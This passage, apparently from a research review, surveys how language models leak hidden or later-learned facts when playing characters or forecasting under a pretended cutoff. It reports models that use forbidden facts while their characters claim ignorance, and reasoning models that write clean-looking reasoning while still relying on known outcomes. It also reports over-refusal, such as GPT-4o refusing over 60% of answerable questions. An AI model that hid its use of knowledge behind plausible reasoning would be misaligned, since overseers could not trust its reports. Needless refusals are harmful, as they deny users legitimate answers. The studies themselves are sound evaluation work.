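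In the same four models, the hidden fact also affected where characters chose to search. Switching it from one place to the other shifted their choices by 63.3 points for unheard speech, 55.5 for private messages, 54.7 for foreign speech and 49.2 for hidden actions. In a game, players would see a guard walk straight to a hiding place nobody had told him about, even if he never mentioned it.

### Proprietary models

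Zhang ran the proprietary models on the main conditions of Study 1, using only the question about what the speakers had said, which had produced the most leaks in open-weight models. Zhang tested these models with four ways of stating a limit. Net use was at most 1 point in all four for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, while the maximum was 5.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Permitted use was at least 99% in all five models, so they did not limit net use by having the character plead ignorance.

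The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26.0 points with a list of languages. It leaked more, 35.8 points, with a flag marking the remark as not understood, although the same change helped the open-weight models on average. Sonnet leaked even though it recognised what the character could perceive in 96.5% of scenes. Zhang had set all the proprietary models to the least reasoning they allowed. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet's 26.0 points fell to 3.0 and permitted use reached 100%. Its poor result therefore depended largely on a setting that a developer can change, though more reasoning is slower and costs more.

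Size alone does not explain the good results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far larger than the 11 models in the main experiments, leaked 71.2 points for foreign speech and 78.3 for inaudible speech, even though it stated the character's limits correctly in every scene.

### Sensitivity to format

Two open-weight models used unheard speech far more in Study 1 than in Study 2. Gemma-4-31B had a net use of 51 percentage points in Study 1 and 4 in Study 2, and Qwen3.8-27B had 60 and 9. To find the cause, Zhang started from the Study 2 prompts and replaced the system prompt, the character sheet, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the question with their Study 1 versions, first one at a time and then together. The table shows net use of unheard speech, in percentage points, for five of the models.

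| Model | Study 2 prompt | New data layout | New character sheet | New question | New system prompt | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 19 | 68 | 9 | 10 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 87 | 70 | 100 | 26 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run | not run | 21.4 |

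Changing the layout of the data accounted for nearly all of the difference in Gemma-4-31B, and changing the character sheet accounted for nearly all of it in Qwen3.8-27B. The same two changes had similar effects on 96 new scenes, raising Gemma from 0 to 96 points and Qwen from 6 to 72. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero after each single change that Zhang tried but leaked after all four together, so a developer who tested one change at a time would have missed the leak. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four changes.

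None of these changes altered what the character was supposed to know, and open-weight models used the same speech in 80% to 100% of replies when the character could hear it. A low leak rate measured with one prompt format therefore may not hold for another. Removing the hidden event from the prompt is safer, and it brought leaks to about zero in Zhang's filtering tests.

### Explanations from fiction

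Zhang suggests that models may have picked up the habit from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and mention things a character didn't notice, so a model trained on them has learned to continue a scene using everything on the page. If so, a model that writes a character's line as the author of the scene should leak about as much as one that speaks as the character.

Study 3 tested this on the open-weight models. When prompted as characters, they leaked the hidden content at 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for inaudible speech, compared with 76 and 81 when prompted as authors. A third group of prompts asked the models to narrate the scene. Narrators may reveal what a character missed, and in this role the models stated the hidden content at 95 and 97 points, which confirms that they had access to it.

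The prediction held, but other explanations fit the result too. Words in a prompt generally make the same words more probable in the reply, and this would affect an author and a character alike. It would also explain why the question about what the speakers had said produced the most leaks, since the hidden remark directly answers that question.

The format experiments don't settle the matter either. A fuller character sheet, which makes a prompt more like a story, greatly increased leaks in Qwen3.8-27B. But in Gemma-4-31B, the arrangement of JSON data caused the leaks, and that has little to do with novels. The proprietary models were presumably trained on plenty of fiction too, yet most of them complied.

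There is better evidence that a model can learn such a habit from text written by someone who knows everything. In *Is this the real life?* (2024), one model wrote every part in conversations between people with private information, and the speakers used secrets they had no way of knowing. Models fine-tuned on these conversations learned the same implausible strategies. Nobody has shown that novels have this effect in ordinary training, which would require comparing models trained with and without them.

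Zhang also tested whether reasoning before the reply helps open-weight models. Across seven of them, average net use of foreign speech didn't change, while net use of inaudible speech fell by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 points to 18 while its permitted use rose from 61% to 100%. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, rising from 63 points to 89. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", then had the character reveal where the wallet was. Reasoning gives a model a chance to apply the limit, but it can also repeat the forbidden fact just before the reply.

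### Predicting what an uninformed person will do

*SimpleToM* provides separate evidence for the gap between tracking and compliance, without role-play. It contains 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. The stories never state that the character is unaware, so here the model has to infer it from the fact that nobody can see into a closed can. Three human annotators had to approve every story.

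The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is far below what guessing would produce. It usually judged the character's action as if the character had known the hidden fact. The models are all more than a year old, so the table is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

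Telling models to think step by step helped only somewhat, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's answer discussed the danger of the snake at length and concluded that the neighbour would keep away, but it didn't address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. A reminder of the model's own answer about awareness worked better, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. Llama-3.1-405B improved slightly more on behaviour, from 58.2% to 89.5%, but reached only 25.8% on judgment.

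Saxena and colleagues repeated the test on three open-weight models and found gaps of 21 to 72 points between awareness and the other two questions combined. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 26.2% on judgment in their test, compared with 88.1% and 54.6% in *SimpleToM*. Differences in prompting and scoring may explain the discrepancy, which is a reason not to treat the exact size of the gap as a fixed property of a model.

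The gap also depends on the task. On OpenToM, a benchmark of stories with several characters, the gap between questions about attitudes and questions that required further reasoning about beliefs was at most 8.5 points for the same three models. On DynToM, which follows people's mental states as they change over several scenes, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a correct table of each person's mental states. Accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 19.7% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 13.0% to 14.5% in GPT-oss-20B, where guessing would score about 13%. An accurate record in the prompt was not enough for these models to answer reliably, though they were small and many of the questions were hard for reasons unrelated to hidden facts.

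SimpleToM's questions are about somebody else and have two fixed answers, whereas Zhang's model plays a character and speaks freely. The failure appears in both, so it is unlikely to come only from role-play or from Zhang's scoring method. *CHARM* (2026) makes a similar comparison for facts that a model learned in training.

### Longer scenes and indirect leaks

Zhang's paper dates from October 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated its experiments. Each scene comes from a template and contains one hidden fact. A real game might have dozens of characters and hundreds of events, with different characters aware of each.

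*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested characters from eight novels with 4,386 multiple-choice questions, each tied to a point in the story. The fifth option was that the character didn't know, and it was correct for 1,944 of the questions. When the model received no text from the novel, it chose that option in 38.2% of these cases. Three common retrieval methods, which search the whole book for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, reduced this to between 9% and 11%, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

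This agrees with Zhang's finding that a forbidden fact in the prompt tends to appear in the reply, but it is weaker evidence of leaks because the questions have no matched counterparts. A character who guesses wrong fails in the same way as one who uses a forbidden passage, and the model may also remember the novel from training.

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), Ma, Yan and colleagues had models narrate 100 games based on films, for up to 100 turns, against a player who tried to break the plot. They describe leaks, such as a character identifying the villain before the story has provided that information, but didn't count them separately from other broken plot rules. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without any detected conflict in 42% of games. *STAGE* (2026) has models play characters at chosen points in 151 full screenplays and grades whether they stay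 within what the character knows. It gives the model only memories the character has acquired by then, so it doesn't test whether a model can disregard forbidden events in its prompt.

Zhang's experiments are also limited because the scoring program looks for named objects and places. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, show how much such a count can miss. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but when the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A second copy of the model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret. For five of the seven models, the copy was right 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

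A stronger instruction, to avoid anything associated with the word, made most models overcorrect. Claude Opus 4.6, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at 90 miles an hour. For six of the seven models, the reader now picked the wrong story significantly more often than chance. For GPT-5.4, the reader was right only 8.8% of the time. Someone who knew about the instruction could therefore recover information by reversing the reader's choices. This is also a leak under the strict test of equal probabilities, because the reply still depends on the hidden word.

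Keeping a secret is a different task from speaking as someone who never knew it, and these models are older than the ones Zhang tested. It is still unclear whether the proprietary models that scored near zero on net use would pass a test for indirect influence. Reply length probably matters too. When Holtzman and West asked for a short joke instead of a story, the reader did no better than chance, partly because some models produced the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Zhang's characters mostly answer in a line or two, which leaves less room for indirect leaks than a long scene.

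## Tests with forbidden facts in the model's training

The characters in Zhang's scenes used facts that were in the prompt. A character from a famous novel is a harder case, because a model trained on text about Harry Potter can name the woman he marries whatever the prompt contains, even when Harry is supposed to be eleven. Suppressing everything the model learned about the books wouldn't help, because much of what the character is allowed to know comes from the same training text.

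Leaks of this kind are also harder to measure. Twin scenes don't work here, because swapping a fact in the weights would mean altering the model. Researchers have mostly asked questions that the character shouldn't be able to answer and counted how often the model answers them. That count includes guesses and inventions as well as leaks.

### Characters at a point in a story

*TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) places 14 characters from four series of novels at particular moments, such as Christmas in Hermione's first year at school. It contains 10,895 interview questions of five types.

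| Type | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Future event | Who is your wife? (to Harry in his first year) | He doesn't know what the interviewer means. |
| Past event, character absent | Did you see Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak? (to Hermione) | She wasn't there. |
| Past event, character present | The same question (to Ron) | He saw it. |
| General knowledge of the past | Who is Dobby? (to Harry in his second year) | He explains who Dobby is. |
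| False premise | How did you join Slytherin? (to Harry in his first year) | He says that he joined Gryffindor. |

Putting the same question to Hermione and Ron tests permitted use, since a model that pleads ignorance every time will fail as Ron.

The main experiment tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on 600 of the questions. The prompt told the model not to mention anything later than the chosen moment. GPT-4 Turbo judged each reply, using a note on what the character should know. GPT-4o replied correctly to 90.0% of questions about events the character had attended, 74.0% of those about events the character had missed and 46.0% of those about future events. No ordinary prompting method got any of the four models above 51% on future events.

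Adding passages from the novels to the prompt helped little with these questions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on future events fell from 46.5% to 33.5% when the search covered the whole series, and rose to 50.0% when it covered only earlier events. Restricting the search kept later passages out of the prompt, but the model had already learned the story during training.

Ahn and colleagues proposed Narrative-Experts, a method that makes up to two extra calls to the same model before the character speaks. In the first call, the model identifies the book and chapter of the event in the question and labels the event as past or future for the character. If the event is in the future, the program adds a note of this to the prompt, with an instruction not to answer. If it is in the past, the model judges in a second call whether the character was present, and if not, the program adds a note that the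 character was absent.

With these notes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 94.5% on future events and from 74.0% to 84.0% on events the character had missed. It fell from 90.0% to 83.0% on events the character had attended, because the extra calls sometimes gave the wrong label. GPT-4o could evidently place most events in time when that was its only task, so its original errors were mostly failures to follow instructions. The method helped the smaller Mistral 7B much less, raising its accuracy on future events from 44.5% to 55.0%.

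Not every failure on a future event is a leak from training, though. Half of these questions in the sample described the event, for example by asking Harry in his first year how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts. A model that had never been trained on the books might also answer as if the event had happened.

### Checking a draft against a confidence threshold

Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, left the model free to use its training knowledge in a draft and then removed the doubtful parts. Their method, RoleFact, has five steps:

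1. The program searches the story's script for relevant passages, and the model drafts a reply in character.
2. The model splits the draft into single claims.
3. It checks each claim against the passages and keeps those they support.
4. For every other claim, it judges several times whether the story supports it. If it says yes k times out of m, the claim stays only if k/m reaches a threshold t.
5. It rewrites the draft without the claims that failed.

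The researchers set the threshold t at 0.6, so with ten checks a claim would need six approvals. A higher threshold reduced errors about time but also made the replies less informative.

RoleFact's best-known result is a 44% reduction in temporal errors, meaning claims the character could not yet make. It comes from GPT-3.5 answering questions about particular scenes, where these errors fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. The reduction was 33% when the same model completed dialogue from the scripts, and 15% when Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, answered the scene questions. GPT-3.5's use of permitted facts fell only slightly. Its replies to the scene questions contained 4.6 supported facts on average, compared with 4.8 without RoleFact and 4.3 when the program removed everything the passages didn't support.

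Step 4 tests whether a claim fits the story as a whole, not whether the character knows it yet. One error that Sadeq and colleagues wanted to prevent is Harry talking in his first year about producing the Patronus charm, which he learns later. The claim is true in the story, so a model that knows the books well could approve it every time. The threshold is therefore better suited to removing inventions than to removing facts the character hasn't learned yet.

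The same experiments show why a developer can't simply shut out training knowledge. When the researchers made the prompts anonymous, so that GPT-3.5 could draw less on what it had learned about the stories, the share of its claims supported by the script fell from 72% to 56%.

### Recognising a limit and abstaining

*CHARM*, from September 2026, tests tracking and compliance separately for facts learned in training. It has 40 characters, half real and half fictional, with eight from each of five regions: the English-speaking countries (the US and UK), Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. It tests the 20 historical characters, using the contemporary ones as people they shouldn't know about.

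In the first test, the model plays Shakespeare and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether he knows what a smartphone is, or whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess player in *The Queen's Gambit*. In the second test, it answers a multiple-choice question about the same thing, such as what he does when his smartphone battery dies, or who taught Beth Harmon to play chess. The correct answer is always "I cannot answer that question", which is one of the five options. The model receives the two questions in separate runs.

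The table gives percentages. The last two columns show how often the model recognised the limit in the first test and then failed to abstain in the second.

| Model | Recognised the limit | Abstained | Recognised but answered: modern things | Recognised but answered: later people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
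| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

In every model, failures after recognising the limit were more common than failures without recognising it. Abstention rates differed greatly between the two kinds of question. GPT-5.5's overall rate of 45.2% combines a very good result on questions about modern things with a very poor one on questions about later people.

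The researchers suggest that specific facts about people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording may also matter. The smartphone question asks what Shakespeare himself does, so answering it means claiming to own a smartphone. The question about Beth Harmon reads like a quiz question, and a model can answer it without taking Shakespeare into account.

### Whether the model held the fact

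A model that fails to abstain may be guessing, so for questions about later people, *CHARM* checks whether the model knew the answer it gave. For example, a model playing Shakespeare might deny knowing Beth Harmon but then correctly choose the answer that the custodian at her orphanage taught her. *CHARM* then has the model play Beth Harmon and asks who taught her. If the model chooses the custodian again, the case counts as a verified use of training knowledge.

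GPT-5.5 passed this check in 510 of 519 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 388, whereas guessing would succeed in about a fifth. With no role, the two models answered the same questions correctly in 95.6% and 99.5% of cases, respectively, so the facts were available to them without role-play. Qwen3-8B passed in only 51 of 101 cases, which suggests that many of its correct answers were guesses.

These figures cover only the cases in which the model chose the true answer, and models differ in how often they chose it. Among cases where the model recognised the limit but failed to abstain, Gemini chose the true answer about 95% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 81%. GPT-4o chose it in only 60 of about 571 cases, or 11%, whereas picking at random among the four options other than abstention would give 25%. Most of GPT-4o's failures were false answers that did not reveal the forbidden fact. Those answers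 could still depend on the fact if the model was avoiding it, as the storytellers in Holtzman and West's experiment avoided their secret word. GPT-4o may instead have chosen the false options because they sounded more like something an ignorant person would say.

### Differences between regions

Averaged over the six models, the rate of recognising a limit and then failing to abstain was highest for Spanish characters (56.0%), followed by characters from the English-speaking countries (48.6%), China (45.7%), Indonesia (37.9%) and South Korea (36.5%). The verification rate ranged from 68.9% for South Korea to 90.8% for the English-speaking countries. *CHARM* suggests that these differences arise because models have learned more about well-documented Western characters, which makes facts about them harder to withhold.

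The evidence for this is thin. Each region contributes only four historical characters, and the order of the regions differs between models. GPT-5.5 failed least often on the English-speaking countries (38.9%) and more often on South Korea (50.4%), while Qwen3-8B failed most often on South Korea. The mix of questions also varies by region. Models fail more often on questions about later people, which make up 51% of the English-language set and 57% of the Korean one.

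### The effect of the test format

Some features of *CHARM* could make the gap between recognising a limit and abstaining look larger than it would be in conversation. In the first test, the correct answer is always "No", so a model that habitually answers "No" would score well without understanding anything about Shakespeare. The test has no questions about things he did know, such as a quill, to reveal this habit. A few labels are also doubtful. For example, the boxer Rocky Balboa is labelled as a character from before 1900, although the films about him continue into the mobile phone era.

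The prompt for the second test includes a one-line description of the character but doesn't mention limits on knowledge. It twice tells the model to select the correct answer, but also to choose what the character would most likely say. For a question about Beth Harmon, these instructions conflict. A model that picks the true answer may be following the first instruction instead of the second.

Multiple choice also restricts how a character can show ignorance. In conversation, Shakespeare could ask who Beth Harmon is, but here the model has to choose a stock phrase over four answers that look like real attempts. Models seem to do much better in free text. Liu, An and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, asked characters about events from other stories, for example by asking Gandalf about Harry Potter's aunt. GPT-4o's replies scored 1.99 out of 2, whereas in *CHARM* it abstained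 on 10.4% of the questions about later people. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Liu's prompts told the model to refuse questions outside the role's knowledge, and the score averages nine qualities of the reply, including style and personality. But the difference is large enough that GPT-4o's result in *CHARM* can't be taken as representative of its behaviour in role-play generally. Zhang found that results were similarly sensitive to format when the facts were in the prompt.

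When the researchers asked GPT-4o both questions in one conversation instead of separately, first whether Shakespeare knew Beth Harmon and then who taught her, abstention on questions about later people rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. They point out that the model may just have been staying consistent with its earlier "No". For a developer, the reason matters less than the result, which resembles the effect of the reminders in SimpleToM and the notes in Narrative-Experts. Developers can easily try asking what the character knows immediately before the real question.

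The second test doesn't measure how well a model uses the facts it is allowed to use, whereas Tang and colleagues' novel-based benchmark scores refusal and permitted recall separately. *CHARM* shows that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both fairly recent models, will often give a fact about someone from training while playing a character who says they have never heard of that person. It doesn't show how often the models would do this in a normal scene, with a proper description of the character and an instruction to respect it.

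### Detecting errors about a character

If a model can't be relied on to withhold facts, a second check on the reply might catch the ones it reveals. This check requires a model to notice when a statement doesn't fit the character. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested that ability with nine well-known characters. They took 495 true statements from the characters' Wikipedia articles and made two false versions of each, which gave 990 questions.

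One version of the question contains an error that the character could correct. Beethoven, for instance, is asked whether he remembers his violin teacher Karl Amenda, who was in fact a friend. The other version mentions something the character could never have heard of, as when Martin Luther King is asked whether his father created the programming language Python. The model passes if it corrects the error in the first version and expresses doubt or confusion about the second. Another model judges the replies.

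None of the 21 models caught more than 65% of either kind of error. GPT-4o caught 44.2% of the errors that the character could correct and 52.2% of those beyond the character's knowledge. The first kind is probably harder to catch because the false statement looks so much like the true one.

The researchers then tried several ways of helping three weaker models. The table shows the percentage of errors that GPT-3.5 caught.

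| Method | Errors the character could correct | Things the character could not know |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.8 | 25.3 |
| Review and revise the first reply | 23.8 | 26.3 |
| Worked examples | 26.3 | 61.4 |
| Passages from the character's Wikipedia article | 47.1 | 28.5 |
| Worked examples and passages | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| Full method | 74.1 | 85.9 |

In the full method, the model restates who the character is and recalls some related facts. The program uses these to search the Wikipedia article. The model then writes a sceptical comment on the question and answers it with all of this and some worked examples in its prompt.

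The second row is the most relevant to checking replies. Asking GPT-3.5 to review its own answer changed almost nothing, and asking Llama-3-8B to do the same lowered detection of things the character could not know from 58.2% to 51.5%. Simply telling a model to check its work is therefore a poor safeguard, at least for models of that generation. A checker needs a source to compare the reply with, which would be Kₜ for a speaker with a knowledge state.

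The results have two limits as evidence about leaks. All 990 questions contain an error, so they don't measure how often the full method would make a character doubt something true. The scoring is also strict about what counts as knowledge. Llama-3-8B, playing King without help, replied that he was not the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. Zhang, Nie and colleagues count this as a failure because King should not recognise the name, but the reply only repeats words from the question. There is a clearer leak in another of their examples, where GPT-3.5 played Isaac Newton and described Marie Curie's work in chemistry while denying that she was of his time.

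### Training a model to refuse in character

Further training could teach a model when a particular role should refuse, but the main danger is that the model learns to refuse too often. Liu and colleagues measured both effects using ordinary questions and four kinds of questions that call for a refusal or a correction. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion weights in two ways, by adjusting all the weights and by adjusting only a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA.

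They also tried changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, without any training. They ran the model on questions it should refuse and questions it should answer, and took the average difference between the activations as a direction d. When the activations h for a new question are similar enough to d, the program replaces them with h + λd, where λ sets how strongly the change pushes the model towards refusal.

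The table gives the average scores out of 2 on three of the five kinds of question.

| Method | Ordinary questions | Questions with a false fact from the story | Events the character missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.87 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Training all weights | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Changing activations | 1.86 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Full training and LoRA both gained a little on the difficult questions and lost a similar amount on the ordinary ones. Mistral-7B did worst when the researchers trained all its weights, falling from 1.88 to 1.58 on ordinary questions and also getting worse on missed events. Changing the activations brought comparable gains with almost no loss on ordinary questions. When five people rated replies by Llama-3-8B, the order on ordinary questions was the same but the differences were smaller: 1.94 with an instruction only, 1.92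 with changed activations, 1.89 after full training and 1.84 after LoRA.

These scores can't be converted into a rate of wrongly refused questions, because a reply can also lose points for style or accuracy. *RefusalBench* (2025) measures that rate for models that answer questions from supplied passages without playing a role. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

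The newer training methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training makes the ones that score well more likely. *Character-R1* (2026) rewards the model for finding and checking relevant facts about the character in its reasoning before it replies. *CRPO* (2026) adjusts how far training may move the model from its starting point based on the difficulty of the role, so that the model isn't forced to imitate knowledge it lacks. Both report that characters stay within their knowledge better than they do after ordinary training on examples.

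The scoring rule can also discourage needless refusals. In *MOA* (2025), a reply gets zero if it answers a question beyond the character's knowledge or refuses a question within that knowledge. *RoleMRC* (2025) contains training examples in which a role answers, refuses or makes an attempt, depending on whether a passage contains the answer and on what the role is able to do.

Trained refusal may also depend on the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on questions, half of which came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when there was no answer. When the researchers tested the model without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The experiment didn't involve role-play, but the result is a reason to keep the character's limits in the prompt even after training a model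 to respect them.

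## Comparisons between pretended and real ignorance

Researchers can't build twin scenes for facts in a model's weights, but they can use dates instead. A model whose training text ends in January 2025 may have learned how an event in 2023 turned out, but not how one in June 2025 did. If a prompt could make the model ignore everything after January 2023, it should forecast both events equally well, as long as they are equally hard to predict. Better forecasts of the earlier event suggest that the model is still using later knowledge.

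This section compares simulated ignorance, in which a prompt tells a model to ignore facts it has learned, with true ignorance, in which the model never saw them. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends, and a prompt can tell the model to pretend that the cutoff is earlier. The comparison matters most for backtesting, which is testing a forecaster on past events. Researchers backtest because waiting for new events takes months or years, but a model that has learned the outcomes will look like a better forecaster than it is.

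### Forecasts under a pretended cutoff

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 0.67 probability that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025. The correct answer was no, so the forecast scored 0.67² = 0.45. If a country had signed, the forecast would have scored (0.67 − 1)² = 0.11. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

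The forecast comes from an experiment in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers treated 201 as resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff and 276 as resolved after it. Without a pretended cutoff, the models averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed 48% of this gap.

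Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't stop their forecasts from benefiting from later knowledge. GPT-4o checked the written reasoning for references to anything after the pretended cutoff and found none in about 98% of cases. On a sample of 36, its verdicts agreed with those of human readers 94% of the time. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to estimate the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. It reasoned that wars rarely stop within a year, mentioned a rough starting point of 10–20%, and answered 4%. A careful forecaster in 2022 might have said the same, so nobody could identify a leak from this reply alone, only from the average over many questions.

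Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, had slightly cleaner reasoning but a larger remaining gap between later and earlier questions. When the models answered directly, the gap was 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt asked for reasoning, it was 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards both acceptable reasoning and correct answers, so these models learn to construct a respectable argument for an outcome they already know, but they didn't test this explanation. The reasoning models may instead have learned more outcomes. The two groups also aren't cleanly separated, because two of the six "non-reasoning" models were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are trained to reason too.

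### Harder questions or more recent knowledge

Human forecasters on Metaculus didn't find the later questions harder. Their predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training text ends in September 2024, so it couldn't have seen the outcomes, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2's training text runs to about the end of the year. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither had seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so DeepSeek wasn't simply the better forecaster. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

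These checks make difficulty an unlikely explanation, but DeepSeek had also been trained on news from the autumn of 2024, which would help with questions about that winter even if its training data included none of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this effect recency and show how easily it can be mistaken for a leak. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions than on the later half, by up to 0.061, although none of the answers could have been in their training data.

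They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot show how much of a model's advantage comes from leaks, however many questions it answers. One way to estimate this is to compare the model with a control model that has not seen the outcomes. The comparison assumes that, without leaks, both models' scores would change by the same amount over time. The estimate is then the change in the tested model's score minus the change in the control's.

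With the rounded figures above, DeepSeek's score worsened by 0.094 between the late-2024 questions and the later ones, and GPT-5.1's by 0.006. The difference of 0.088 may overstate the effect of memorised outcomes, because GPT-5.1 wasn't trained on the autumn's news and is therefore an imperfect control. But the prompt told both models to ignore everything after January 2023, so using the autumn's news would also be a leak. The imperfect control therefore makes it less clear whether DeepSeek leaked outcomes or earlier news, but casts much less doubt on whether it leaked at all.

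One of Li and colleagues' examples contains such a leak. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 2025, it cited a report from 25 November 2024, nearly two years after the pretended cutoff. They present this as true ignorance, but the ceasefire began days after that report, before the January 2025 cutoff they list for the model, so they evidently missorted this question.

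### The effect of a partial leak

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaking forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast h and the outcome y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the truth, it lowers the Brier score by w(2 − w) times the honest score. Suppose an honest forecaster would give an event a probability of 0.4, and the event happens. The honest score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, lowers the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement.

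The formula also implies that leaks matter most when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. This fits the Metaculus results by subject. The cutoff instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where elections and wars produce a lot of text.

Not every backtest has a large leak. Zhang and Stadie tested for a sudden change at the cutoff, assuming that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop at once. They found one clear leak among leading models. They found no significant leak at the dates they tested in five others that had looked suspicious in a simple before-and-after comparison, though their test can miss small leaks.

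### Answers that depend on a forbidden fact

Prompted cutoffs look much better when the model only has to give the answer that was correct at the time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested three kinds of question on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B:

- Questions about facts ask, for example, who is president of the United States when the pretended year is 2022. The models succeeded in about 82.5% of cases.
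- Questions about word meanings ask for a definition. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70.0%.
- Questions about dependent events ask about something that a forbidden fact changed. With a cutoff in 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. The success rate was only about 19.2%.

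The wording of the Olympics question does not identify the pandemic as the fact the model has to ignore. The model has to recognize that its answer depends on a later event, disregard it and work out what people would have expected otherwise. Reasoning models were much better at this. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 70% to 72% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

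This doesn't necessarily contradict the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found in reasoning models, because the two experiments measure different things. For the questions about facts and dependent events, Gao and colleagues had the model choose between two answers, and counted a success whenever the cutoff changed its choice. A model passes if it leans slightly towards 2021 without the cutoff and slightly towards 2020 with it, even if the pandemic still affects its probabilities. A Brier score would reflect that remaining influence.

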